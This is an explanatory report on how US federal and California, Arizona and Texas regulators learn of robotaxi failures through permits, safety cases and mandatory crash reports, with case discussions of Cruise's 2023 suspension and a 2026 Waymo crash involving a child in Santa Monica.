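# How regulators learn of robotaxi failures, and what this shows about AI incident reporting

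## Who oversees robotaxis and who holds the evidence

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software does the driving, usually with no person at the wheel. People order one through an app in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and about a dozen other American cities. A robotaxi company needs official permission in states such as California, must report certain failures to government, and can lose the right to operate. Few other AI systems face comparable oversight, so robotaxi companies' records are some of the best evidence on how incident reporting works for AI already in public use.

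An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) capture the surroundings. Many times a second, software identifies the vehicles, people and objects nearby, predicts where each will go, chooses a path, and steers, brakes and accelerates to follow it. The system drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather that its maker designed it for and regulators permit. Outside that domain, or when something breaks, the car should come to a safe stop.

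Companies also keep remote assistance staff on call to advise or direct driverless cars. At Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American service, these staff can look at live views from the car's cameras and answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggest a path. The driving system keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion.

### Federal, state and city authority

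No single agency oversees every aspect of robotaxis. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the car as a product by setting safety standards, investigating defects and overseeing recalls, which are formal notices of a safety defect in a vehicle or its software, with a remedy. It does not approve driving systems before they reach the public. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards if it sees signs of a problem. For nearly a decade it has encouraged developers to submit safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary, and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech. The agency learns of crashes mainly through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

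States decide whether a robotaxi may operate, and California divides that decision between two agencies. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling for the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), describes the sequence. A company must first get a permit from the state Department of Motor Vehicles (the California DMV), which regulates the driving. It can then apply to the CPUC for a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine firms hold, which lets it carry passengers. If the DMV suspends or revokes the company's DMV permit, its authority to carry passengers lapses automatically.

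The DMV has wide discretion. Regulations it finalized in April 2026 let it revoke a permit when a company's driving poses an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, or an "imminent hazard". Inside Global Tech notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk".

Arizona and Texas took a lighter approach. Under a 2021 Arizona law, a company certifies to the state transportation department that its driverless cars can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017. In 2025 its legislature added a state authorization for commercial driverless service. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles issues the authorization and can suspend or revoke it.

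San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin hold little permitting power over robotaxis, so oversight there comes mostly from state and federal rules. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission authorized Waymo's service in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. The city challenged the decision in court, but the authorization stood.

A Californian city can only comment. The Los Angeles transportation department, for instance, asked the CPUC to require a new attestation when a company adds a new type of road, such as freeways. The attestation is the company's statement that its cars have spent 30 days on California roads before they take passengers. Baker proposed to refuse the request, reasoning that an established carrier already has the road experience. San Francisco's transport agencies asked for more public information about where and when the cars may operate, and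 Baker largely agreed with them in the proposal.

Cities do have some power over robotaxis. In California, a carrier needs an airport's consent to serve its terminals, and San Francisco owns its airport. Under the DMV's 2026 regulations, local officials can also send a company an emergency message identifying an area to avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area and stay out. Neither power lets a city decide whether robotaxis run on its streets. But city police, firefighters and bus drivers encounter the cars every day, which makes these workers important witnesses.

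### The scale of service in late 2026

On September 1, 2026, Waymo counted 14 cities where it was giving riders driverless trips. It has since opened in Las Vegas. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports 15 cities, based on the company's ride map at the end of October, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports 13 "operating areas" in mid-November. The two articles probably count different units.

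Waymo's ridership has grown fast. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February, and in March it announced 500,000 paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. California accounts for a large part of that. Using data published by the CPUC, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. The busiest state also has unusually heavy reporting duties, and much less is public about the same cars elsewhere.

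Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, relays estimates by Bloomberg from the start of September:

| Metropolitan area | Waymo cars | Service area (square km) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin (through Uber) | over 300 | over 390 |
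| Atlanta (through Uber) | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 150 |
| Houston | over 50 | 130 |

San Antonio and Denver had dozens of cars each. The investor-research site Sacra put the national fleet at about 4,000 in early November, so San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin together had roughly half of it.

Waymo's rivals are smaller. Amazon's Zoox, whose purpose-built vehicle has no windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer, announced larger pilot areas in Las Vegas and San Francisco in March 2026. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. Most of the public record on robotaxi failures therefore concerns Waymo and Cruise.

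### Why the company starts with the evidence

After an ordinary crash, a police officer can interview the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver and often nobody inside. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026.

The remaining evidence is data that the company collects. A driving system can log the car's position and speed, the images and distance measurements from its sensors, the objects the software identified, the paths it predicted for them, the path it chose, and the commands it sent to the brakes and steering. When remote staff help, the request, the views they had and their reply can also be recorded. Beyond any legal minimum, the company decides how much of this to keep and for how long. California's Vehicle Code requires a recorder that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a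 collision, and the data must be kept for three years. This requirement covers only collisions, so it does not apply when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching anything.

Outside evidence, such as a bystander's video, can show that a car drove into a closed lane, but not whether the software missed the cones or detected them and planned a path through them anyway. A regulator needs to know which happened to judge whether a fix will work. Finding out requires the car's logs, and most of the people who know how to read them work for the company.

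The CPUC's staff may inspect any records that a carrier keeps, and carriers must give the commission a list of every vehicle in use, so the commission should have the fleet numbers that the press has to estimate. But inspectors have to know that something happened before they can ask for the file on it, which is hard given the number of events. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 201 collisions in California, where the CPUC counts any contact, however minor. In the same quarter its cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops, about 800 for every collision. Most were presumably routine, but in some the software was about to do something wrong, and an inspector can't identify those from the total.

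### Five steps from failure to action

For a failure to reach a regulator who can do something about it, five things have to happen.

1. The company notices it. A crash that sets off an airbag is hard to miss. A car that waits too long in front of an ambulance may look, in the logs, like a car being careful, and the company may learn otherwise only when the fire department complains.

2. A rule makes it reportable. For years the reporting rules centered on collisions. California's 2026 regulations add other categories, among them system failures and cars that stop and cannot go on. An event that fits no category can stay inside the company quite lawfully.

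3. The company files the report in time. Deadlines vary a great deal. A company has 72 hours to respond when California police notify it of an alleged traffic violation, whereas the CPUC's statistics come out by the quarter: in late November 2026 the newest public figures stopped at the end of September. Quarterly data can reveal a trend, but it arrives too late to stop a fault that is on the road this week.

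4. The report says what mattered. A company can file on time, answer every question on the form and still leave out the central fact. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 partly because, in the department's view, the company had misrepresented safety information after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian.

5. The regulator understands the report and can act on it. This takes staff who can follow a technical account, and it takes legal power. The two do not always sit in the same place. A city's traffic engineers may grasp at once why a stalled car matters at a particular junction, and have no permit to suspend.

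The first four steps all depend on the company, but sometimes a witness alerts the regulator first. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on freeways across the state (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the DMV acted after a driverless Waymo tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Because the Highway Patrol is a state agency, the state could learn of the incident without a company report.

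The DMV's order applied only in California. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo chose to pause freeway rides nationwide, including in Phoenix, Austin and Miami, while it evaluated its cars' performance. In San Diego, which the order did cover, local transportation officials took the opportunity to ask for more say over how the cars operate, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026). They could also point to an incident at one of the city's trolley stations.

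## What companies must disclose to get and keep a permit

Crash reports and recalls follow a failure, but a permit application comes earlier, while the company still needs the state's approval. That makes it a good time for officials to learn how a driving system works and why its maker believes it is safe. California has the most demanding requirements. The California DMV's April announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the state's new rules as the most comprehensive in the nation.

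### The DMV application

A company tests with a safety driver in the car, then tests without one, and only then applies for deployment, which includes carrying passengers for a fee. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and other light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The miles must cover the intended operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself, so a company can't get a permit for downtown San Francisco by testing only on quiet suburban streets.

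The test miles can catch a system that is plainly not ready, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026, so even at one mile a ride, its fleet covers the 50,000 miles of one phase in a day. If a fault shows up on average once in a million miles, the chance of seeing it at least once in the 100,000 miles of both phases is 1 − e^(−0.1), or a little under 10%.

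For those, the DMV relies more on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the California DMV's rules, lists five subjects for it. Functional safety concerns hazards from parts or code that malfunction. Safety of the intended function concerns hazards from shortcomings in the design itself, as when a working camera and bug-free software still fail to recognize an overturned truck. The others are artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. A company that leaves out any of the "core safety information" must justify the omission, and the DMV can consult outside experts.

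However, the DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description of the evidence, not the evidence itself. It can ask for more, but to know what to ask for, its staff or consultants have to work out from the company's own summary where the weak points might be.

The application also includes a year of figures from testing. A robotaxi company files its test miles, copies of the collision reports it sent to NHTSA, its hard-braking events, and a summary of vehicle immobilizations (the DMV's category for driverless cars that have stopped and cannot continue). Companies enter these on the department's electronic templates, which should make applicants easier to compare. Makers of cars that still need a human ready to take over report system failures instead of immobilizations. The robotaxi list does not include system failures, so the figures may omit a fault if the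 car recovered without crashing, braking hard or becoming immobilized.

The collision reports are copies of the federal ones, so any information missing from the federal version is missing from these too. California's older rules also required a full description of what caused each test collision that injured someone or did more than $1,000 of damage, and of what the company did about it. The 2026 revision appears to have removed that requirement, judging by how the DMV renumbered the clauses. The department may expect the safety case to provide the same information, but a requirement to describe the causes of each crash is more specific.

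Much of the remaining paperwork concerns the cars' limits. The company lists the conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably (the rules give snow, fog, wet roads and construction zones as examples) and describes what a car does when it encounters one. It explains how it monitors the cars, what happens if the communication link degrades, and which staff do what after a car stops itself. It must also notify local authorities in writing of the roads its cars will use, the start date and the hours of operation. That notice need not contain the safety case or any test data, so a city learns little from it about how the cars behave.

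Someone at the company signs each plan and report under penalty of perjury, certifying that the contents are correct, so a false figure is risky for the signer. But the signer can truthfully certify a document that leaves out something nobody asked for. Another clause partly addresses this by letting the DMV suspend a permit over misleading information in an application or any later submission.

The DMV has 30 business days to tell a company whether its application is complete, and another 30 to send corrections. It must approve a complete application if it is satisfied that the driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Before 2026, the test was whether the vehicles were safe to operate on public roads. Neither test sets a maximum crash rate, so the decision depends on how well DMV staff can judge the company's argument.

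### When a company has to apply again

A DMV deployment permit has no expiry date. It lasts until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so there is no renewal at which the company has to make its case afresh. New applications come instead from changes to the service. A company must apply, and wait for approval, before it:

- adds a geographic area or a type of road
- raises the cars' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour
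- removes a restricted condition, such as fog, from its list
- adds a vehicle make or model
- changes its days or hours of operation
- moves to a different level of automation

Each of these requires an updated safety case and, for light vehicles, another 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain.

That list does not include software updates. A company does not have to apply before using a new version of its driving software unless the version brings one of the listed changes, even if it alters how the cars behave around ambulances on streets they already use. Under the rules, companies certify that they will issue updates at least once a year or as safety requires. A company could therefore replace most of the software behind its original safety case without filing a new one. Requiring an application for every update would be unworkable and would slow down fixes. A short notice describing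 significant changes in driving behavior would take much less work.

Approval in advance has limits even where the rules require it. A company needs the DMV's permission to add freeways, but Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that Waymo was already driving on them when the department imposed its November 2026 ban, citing an "imminent hazard". Waymo's freeway service predates the April rules, so the ban is little evidence of whether the new application would have exposed the problem. But some failures will appear only once the cars are in service, and the DMV needs reports to learn of them.

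### The CPUC's passenger safety plans

To get the CPUC's authorization for paid driverless rides, a company submits a passenger safety plan with an advice letter, a formal request that the public can comment on. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), a staff approval of Waymo's latest expansion, lists what the plan must cover. The company must explain how it will reduce the risks of riding without a driver, respond to hostile people inside or outside the car, help riders find the right vehicle and get out of it safely, and answer riders' calls for help. It must also explain how it handles complaints and show that all of these measures work for riders with disabilities.

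The required disclosure mostly describes procedures. The commission leaves it to the DMV to judge whether the cars drive safely, and that division of responsibility has caused trouble since the first large approvals.

Waymo and Cruise both filed requests in December 2022 to offer or expand paid driverless service in San Francisco. City officials wanted the commission to wait until the companies could stop their cars from interfering with first responders. The officials won a two-month delay, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). Unions also asked the commission to wait until it had gathered more safety evidence, Mission Local (2023) reported. On August 10, 2023, the commissioners approved both requests three to one, allowing service at all hours with no cap on the number of cars, according to KSL's *San Francisco 'robotaxi' service by autonomous vehicles gets greenlight for 24/7 operations*.

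Genevieve Shiroma, the dissenting commissioner, said the companies' data were not "granular" enough and that approval on such a record was premature, according to SFist's *State Commission Votes to Approve Autonomous Taxi Expansion in San Francisco* (2023). By then San Francisco had seen dozens of incidents with stalled or misbehaving robotaxis, and the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said it was not firefighters' job "to babysit" them. When the commission voted, the city had witnesses to these incidents, but the companies had the logs.

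Less than three months later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, a public table of approvals, lists Cruise's August authorization as stayed. The suspension followed a crash in October and Cruise's account of it, so it doesn't show that finer data would have changed the vote. The commission did give Shiroma's complaint some support when it adopted new data reporting requirements in November 2024.

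Waymo kept its authorization and has expanded three times since. Huneycutt gives the dates:

| Waymo's request | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | before filing | Dec 12, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Los Angeles area, more of the Peninsula | Jan 11, 2024 | Jan 19, 2024 | Mar 1, 2024 | 42 |
| San José, more of the Peninsula | Mar 17, 2025 | Mar 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
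| More of Northern and Southern California, new Ojai vehicle | Nov 21, 2025 | Jan 28, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | 198 |

The commissioners voted on the original request, and staff decided the later ones, considering only whether Waymo's updated safety plan met the existing requirements. Opponents asked the commissioners to review the 2024 staff approval, and the commissioners upheld it that June.

This narrow scope limits what outsiders can contribute. When Waymo applied to expand in January 2026, San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks, and cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as an example. Staff ruled the protest out of scope because road safety was the DMV's responsibility and local control belonged in the commission's separate rulemaking.

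A protest can succeed if the company's filing contains material errors or omissions, but these are hard for a city to show when the company has the data. The transit agency's concerns may still have had some effect. On May 1 staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about rider safety during "operational disruptions". Two weeks later Waymo described its incident response teams, its mitigations and how it communicates with riders. Huneycutt does not say what prompted the question, but it covers some of the same ground as the protest.

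### The 2026 proposal on disclosure, reinstatement and airports

The proposed decision that Commissioner Matthew Baker issued in September 2026 would expand what companies must disclose while they hold a CPUC permit. The commission runs a pilot program, in which companies carry passengers without charging, and a deployment program for paid rides. Each has a version with a safety driver and one without. Only paid driverless services now have to make their operational design domain public through the commission. The proposal would extend this requirement to driverless pilots and to paid services with a safety driver. Companies would publish a map, a list of cities and counties, hours, road types, weather limits and speeds, and would send updates within one business day of the DMV approving a change.

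Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen and Tesla objected that the DMV already holds this information, and Tesla argued that operational design domains contain trade secrets. The DMV publishes much of it for driverless permit holders, which weakens both the secrecy argument and the claim that the proposal would reveal much. The proposal would be useful because a fire department or a reporter could check whether a car was operating where and when it should have been, while the underlying technical information would stay private.

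The proposal also sets out what a company must show to resume service after a suspension. The commission's earlier decisions conflict on this. A 2018 decision on pilots requires the commission to determine that resuming service is safe, while a 2020 decision on paid service says only that the commission will not restore a company's authority until the DMV has reinstated the company's DMV permit. Under Baker's text, the company would submit proof of that reinstatement and enough information to show that it had fixed the problem that led to the suspension. Staff could then restore the authorization, or refer the case to the commissioners if it raised a new policy question or an unresolved factual dispute.

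San Francisco's transportation agency and its airport wanted a stricter rule. Staff could reinstate only pilots with a safety driver, and only if the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the commission. The distinction is sensible because a company can use test results to prove that it has fixed a braking fault, but if it misled its regulator, the regulator has reason to doubt the evidence it offers for reinstatement. Baker's proposed procedure doesn't treat that case separately, though staff could presumably refer it to their superiors.

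Airports are the main local bodies that can refuse robotaxis. Commission staff post proof of each airport's consent online. Until now, companies could start driverless airport service without identifying risks specific to airports. Baker would require companies to submit the airport's permission, the approved operational design domain that covers the airport, and a safety plan that addresses those risks. Companies already serving airports would have 30 days to update their plans and could keep operating in the meantime.

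Los Angeles's transportation department, service workers' unions and San Francisco taxi drivers asked for figures on airport service, such as the number of trips, pickups and drop-offs, and the effect on congestion. Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla answered that existing reports already cover these trips. An airport can withhold consent, so it could in principle require such figures as a condition of entry. The public might not learn of that requirement, because the proposal would put only the airport's written authorization online. The unions had asked for publication of the contracts and conditions that govern airport service.

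The commission seems to have adopted a version of the proposal on December 3, 2026, but the evidence is thin. It was still working on the new rules at the end of October, when drivers and local officials rallied outside its meeting for more local control, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026), an article for airport passengers on the Chinese portal Sina, reports a unanimous vote on December 3. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), on the same site, adds that a permitted company now needs only the airport's consent and an email to the commission. If so, the final version is looser than Baker's draft, which made driverless services wait for written staff approval. Both articles are labeled as AI-generated from public information, so they are weak evidence for the final wording.

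### What Arizona and Texas ask for

Arizona's self-certification system relies much more on the company's word than California's system does. California companies make similar commitments about traffic laws and safe stops, but they must also describe how the car reaches a safe stop and support their application with test results and a safety case. A certification has some value because it puts a named company on record. But it gives officials very little to question, since a company can sign the same statement whether it has tested its cars thoroughly or has merely convinced itself that they are safe.

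Because Texas can suspend or revoke its state authorization, officials there have something to withhold if a company won't answer their questions.

Waymo operates in all three states, so what California regulators learn about its driving system is presumably relevant in Phoenix and Austin too. Arizona and Texas officials can read what California publishes, such as the CPUC's approval letters and the DMV's summaries of where the cars may drive. They can see the more useful parts of the file, especially the safety case, only if the DMV or Waymo shares them.

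### Is the delay worth it?

The companies and their allies say that California's process is slow and partly redundant. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a September 2026 opinion piece by Steven Greenhut, calls the state notorious for slow, bureaucratic permitting. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California were among those who wrote to the CPUC in support of Waymo's 2026 expansion. Supporters argued that driverless service would reduce crashes and help people who cannot drive. If they are right, each month of delay leads to injuries and lost mobility that incident reports do not record.

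The DMV charges $3,275 per application, which is trivial for companies of this size. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile testing phase in 50 days. Waiting for approval can take longer. Waymo's latest expansion took 266 days from the DMV's approval to the CPUC's. Waymo took 68 days to file with the commission, whose staff took another 93 to ask follow-up questions. Waymo answered in 14 days, and the approval came 91 days later.

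Staff's question about disruptions was reasonable, especially a few months after the San Francisco outage, but they could have asked it in February. Most of the delay came from the agency that reviews passenger procedures, after the agency responsible for road safety had already given its approval. The delay is a good argument for a faster second review with a deadline for staff questions, but a much weaker one against the DMV's application, which provides most of what the state knows about a driving system before the public rides in it.

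## Mandatory crash reports

Officials' most regular source of information about how robotaxis behave in service is the crash reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The agency issued the order in June 2021. It applies in every state, so Waymo has the same federal reporting duty in Phoenix and Austin as in San Francisco.

Before the order, NHTSA's main routine source of information was manufacturers' quarterly "early warning" reports. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency's case for keeping the order, explains why those reports were of little use for automated driving. They include a death only if somebody has already made a claim or alleged a defect, and they do not identify cars with automated systems. A company that operates driverless cars but does not manufacture them does not have to file the reports.

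### What companies have to report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy, currently 106 carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. A new robotaxi company has no duty under the order until NHTSA adds it to the list.

A "crash" is any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes abruptly and a van behind it swerves into a lamppost, the robotaxi counts as involved if anyone alleges that its braking contributed.

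A crash must be reported only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because a safety driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement. A car with nobody at the wheel will almost always meet this condition, so the window matters more for test cars and for Level 2 driver assistance systems, which the order also covers. Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human watches the road.

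A company has five calendar days to report a crash that:

- kills someone
- sends anyone to a hospital for treatment
- includes a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user"
- sets off an airbag
- leaves a vehicle needing a tow, if the company's car had an automated driving system

It does not matter which vehicle the injured person was in, or which one needed the tow.

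Companies must report less serious robotaxi crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if the robotaxi was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, NHTSA gets a report if a robotaxi backs into a parked car and leaves a $600 dent, but not if a human driver does the same to a parked robotaxi.

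The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from any source in any form, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company does not have to verify it first. This keeps companies from waiting to report until they finish their own investigations.

The form records the vehicle, the type of road, what the car hit, how it was moving beforehand, the worst injury anyone has alleged, whether the police investigated, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. The company has to put most of the explanation in a free-text narrative, which it can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public. Cruise's narrative of its October 2023 crash omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

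After a five-day report, the company must file an update if it receives materially new information about any of nine fields, including injuries and the narrative. The update is due by the 15th of the month after the information arrives. But companies do not have to look for new information, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data. If a cyclist rides home after a crash and discovers a fractured wrist the next morning, the company has to update its report only if it hears about the fracture.

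NHTSA uses the reports to choose which crashes to follow up. In the supporting statement, it expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems, not counting updates. It estimates that an analyst can review three-quarters of all reports in about 15 minutes each. In that time, an analyst can probably notice that a car hit a child but not establish the cause of the crash.

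### What changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, moved reporting to a web form but did not change companies' duties, as the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) explains. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) replaced that version in May 2023. The third amendment, in 2025, made the largest changes.

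| | 2021 versions | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | One day | One day | Five days |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | One day if involved | One day if involved | Five days if struck |
| Airbag or tow-away only | One day | Five days | Five days; tow-aways for automated driving only |
| Other automated driving crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with the damage threshold |
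| Follow-up on the most serious crashes | Update at ten days | Update at ten days | Update only if specified facts change |
| Several companies linked to one crash | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Month without a crash | Company must confirm it | Company must confirm it | No report |
| Planned end | June 2024 | Spring 2026 | April 2028 |

NHTSA gave two main reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. First, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Second, most companies contacted NHTSA directly about noteworthy crashes anyway. Filing quickly is of little use if nobody acts on the report for days, but NHTSA could also have fixed that by reading the reports sooner. Relying on direct contact is riskier because the contact is voluntary, and companies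 with something to hide have the most reason to avoid it.

The agency also concluded that reports of minor damage rarely helped its investigations. The threshold filters out many cases in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. But if a software update made robotaxis stop in places where other drivers don't expect it, a run of minor rear-end collisions might be the earliest sign. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice responding to public comments, acknowledges that a stationary car's automation can contribute to a crash. The agency relies on the more severe cases, along with complaints and media reports, to reveal such problems.

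The end of duplicate reports is a smaller loss. When one company built a robotaxi, another wrote its software and a third operated it, all three used to report the same crash. NHTSA found that the extra reports added little and sometimes confused staff who did not realize that the agency already knew about the crash. A company with materially different information must still file its own report.

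These changes and revised estimates of the work involved reduced the estimated burden from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. NHTSA values the remaining work at about $2.4 million a year for the whole industry. That is little for companies of this size, so cost alone would be a weak argument for cutting the reports further.

### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said in a blog post that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). The company reported minor injuries.

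Because the car struck a pedestrian, the crash fell into the most urgent reporting category under every version of the order. The deadlines would have been:

| Version | First report | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2023 | Saturday, January 24 | Monday, February 2, in every case |
| 2025 | Wednesday, January 28 | February 17, if new information arrived in January |

The February 17 date allows for a weekend and a federal holiday. If Waymo had learned on February 1 that the child's injuries were worse than it first thought, its update would not have been due until March 16.

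Waymo told NHTSA that one of its vehicles had struck a child in Santa Monica on the day of the crash. Awan (2026) describes that report as voluntary in *NHTSA opens investigation after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child in Santa Monica*. Waymo filed the mandatory report on January 28, the last day allowed, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists the mandatory report as the prompt for the investigation.

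The case supports NHTSA's claim that companies call about serious crashes. The agency knew about the crash within hours, despite the longer reporting deadline. But it opened a formal investigation only when the required report arrived. With a one-day deadline, NHTSA would have had that report by the weekend and might have opened the investigation sooner.

Waymo's speed figures describe how the car reacted once the child appeared. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously, given that it was within two blocks of a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Investigators planned to examine how Waymo intended its cars to behave around schools, whether the cars obeyed posted speed limits, and what this car did after the impact.

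The investigation covered an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. It was the second recent federal inquiry into how the company's cars behave near children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026).

### Whether the order is still in force

The 2025 amendment reset the order's term, which now runs for three years from April 24, 2025. The law firm Honigman gave an expiry date of April 2026, but it was writing about the 2023 version.

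The crash reports need separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get permission from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect this kind of information. On March 6, 2023, OMB approved them for three years. In a notice published on March 4, 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection. By May 26 it was asking for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed.

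A lapse could matter because the Act says nobody has to respond to a federal information request that lacks a valid OMB control number. A company that failed to report a crash during the gap could try to use this as a defense. Waymo, at least, was still reporting in the summer. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarizes the report Waymo filed under the order about a crash in Los Angeles on July 26, 2026.

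NHTSA's March notice drew 14 comments, most of them in favor of extending the reporting requirement for another three years. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle agencies, backed the extension in its *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*. Commenters also proposed changes, including reports on near misses, which NHTSA rejected as an added burden. NHTSA also kept the 30-second window, partly because changing it would make trends harder to compare.

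NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. According to Honigman, it once scheduled the proposal for a November before the order's old expiry date, which means 2025 at the latest. In May 2026 the agency said it was still planning the rule. A permanent rule would remove the need to keep renewing the order, and NHTSA could not revise it as easily as it has revised the order.

### How California depends on the federal reports

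California regulators base their own crash reporting rules on the federal order. Section 228.34 of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its 2026 rules, requires a company to give the department its full federal report on every reportable crash in the state by the federal deadline. If NHTSA rescinds the federal order, companies must keep reporting to the DMV under that order's June 2025 terms.

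That protects California against a repeal, but not against a weaker order. If NHTSA revises its requirements, the state rule accepts "the equivalent", which seems to mean that a higher damage threshold or a longer deadline would apply in California too. The clause also mentions only rescission, so if the order expired in April 2028, a company might argue that it had never been rescinded.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) relies on the same reports. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) required companies with paid service to submit unredacted copies "simultaneously" with the federal filing if the crash happened during passenger service, which includes waiting for a ride request. The decision mentions one calendar day only to describe the federal deadline at the time, so when NHTSA moved to five days, the CPUC's deadline moved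 too, without a vote in California.

Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission had proposed a crash report modeled on a DMV collision form, due within ten days. Cruise suggested using the federal reports instead, and Waymo later agreed. San Francisco wanted additional details, such as the software version and the car's speed before the collision, and warned that the federal order would expire in 2026. The commission accepted the federal reports to avoid duplication, noting that they covered crashes in both testing and deployment. It also authorized its staff to continue or change the requirement if the order expired, which the DMV's rule does not clearly do.

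California gets more information than NHTSA routinely collects. After a collision, the California DMV can require camera footage, plots of the car's distance from whatever it was about to hit, and the steering and braking commands from the 30 seconds before the collision. The department could use this material to check a company's narrative against what the car recorded. Companies must also tell the DMV when they had no collisions in a reporting period, which NHTSA no longer requires.

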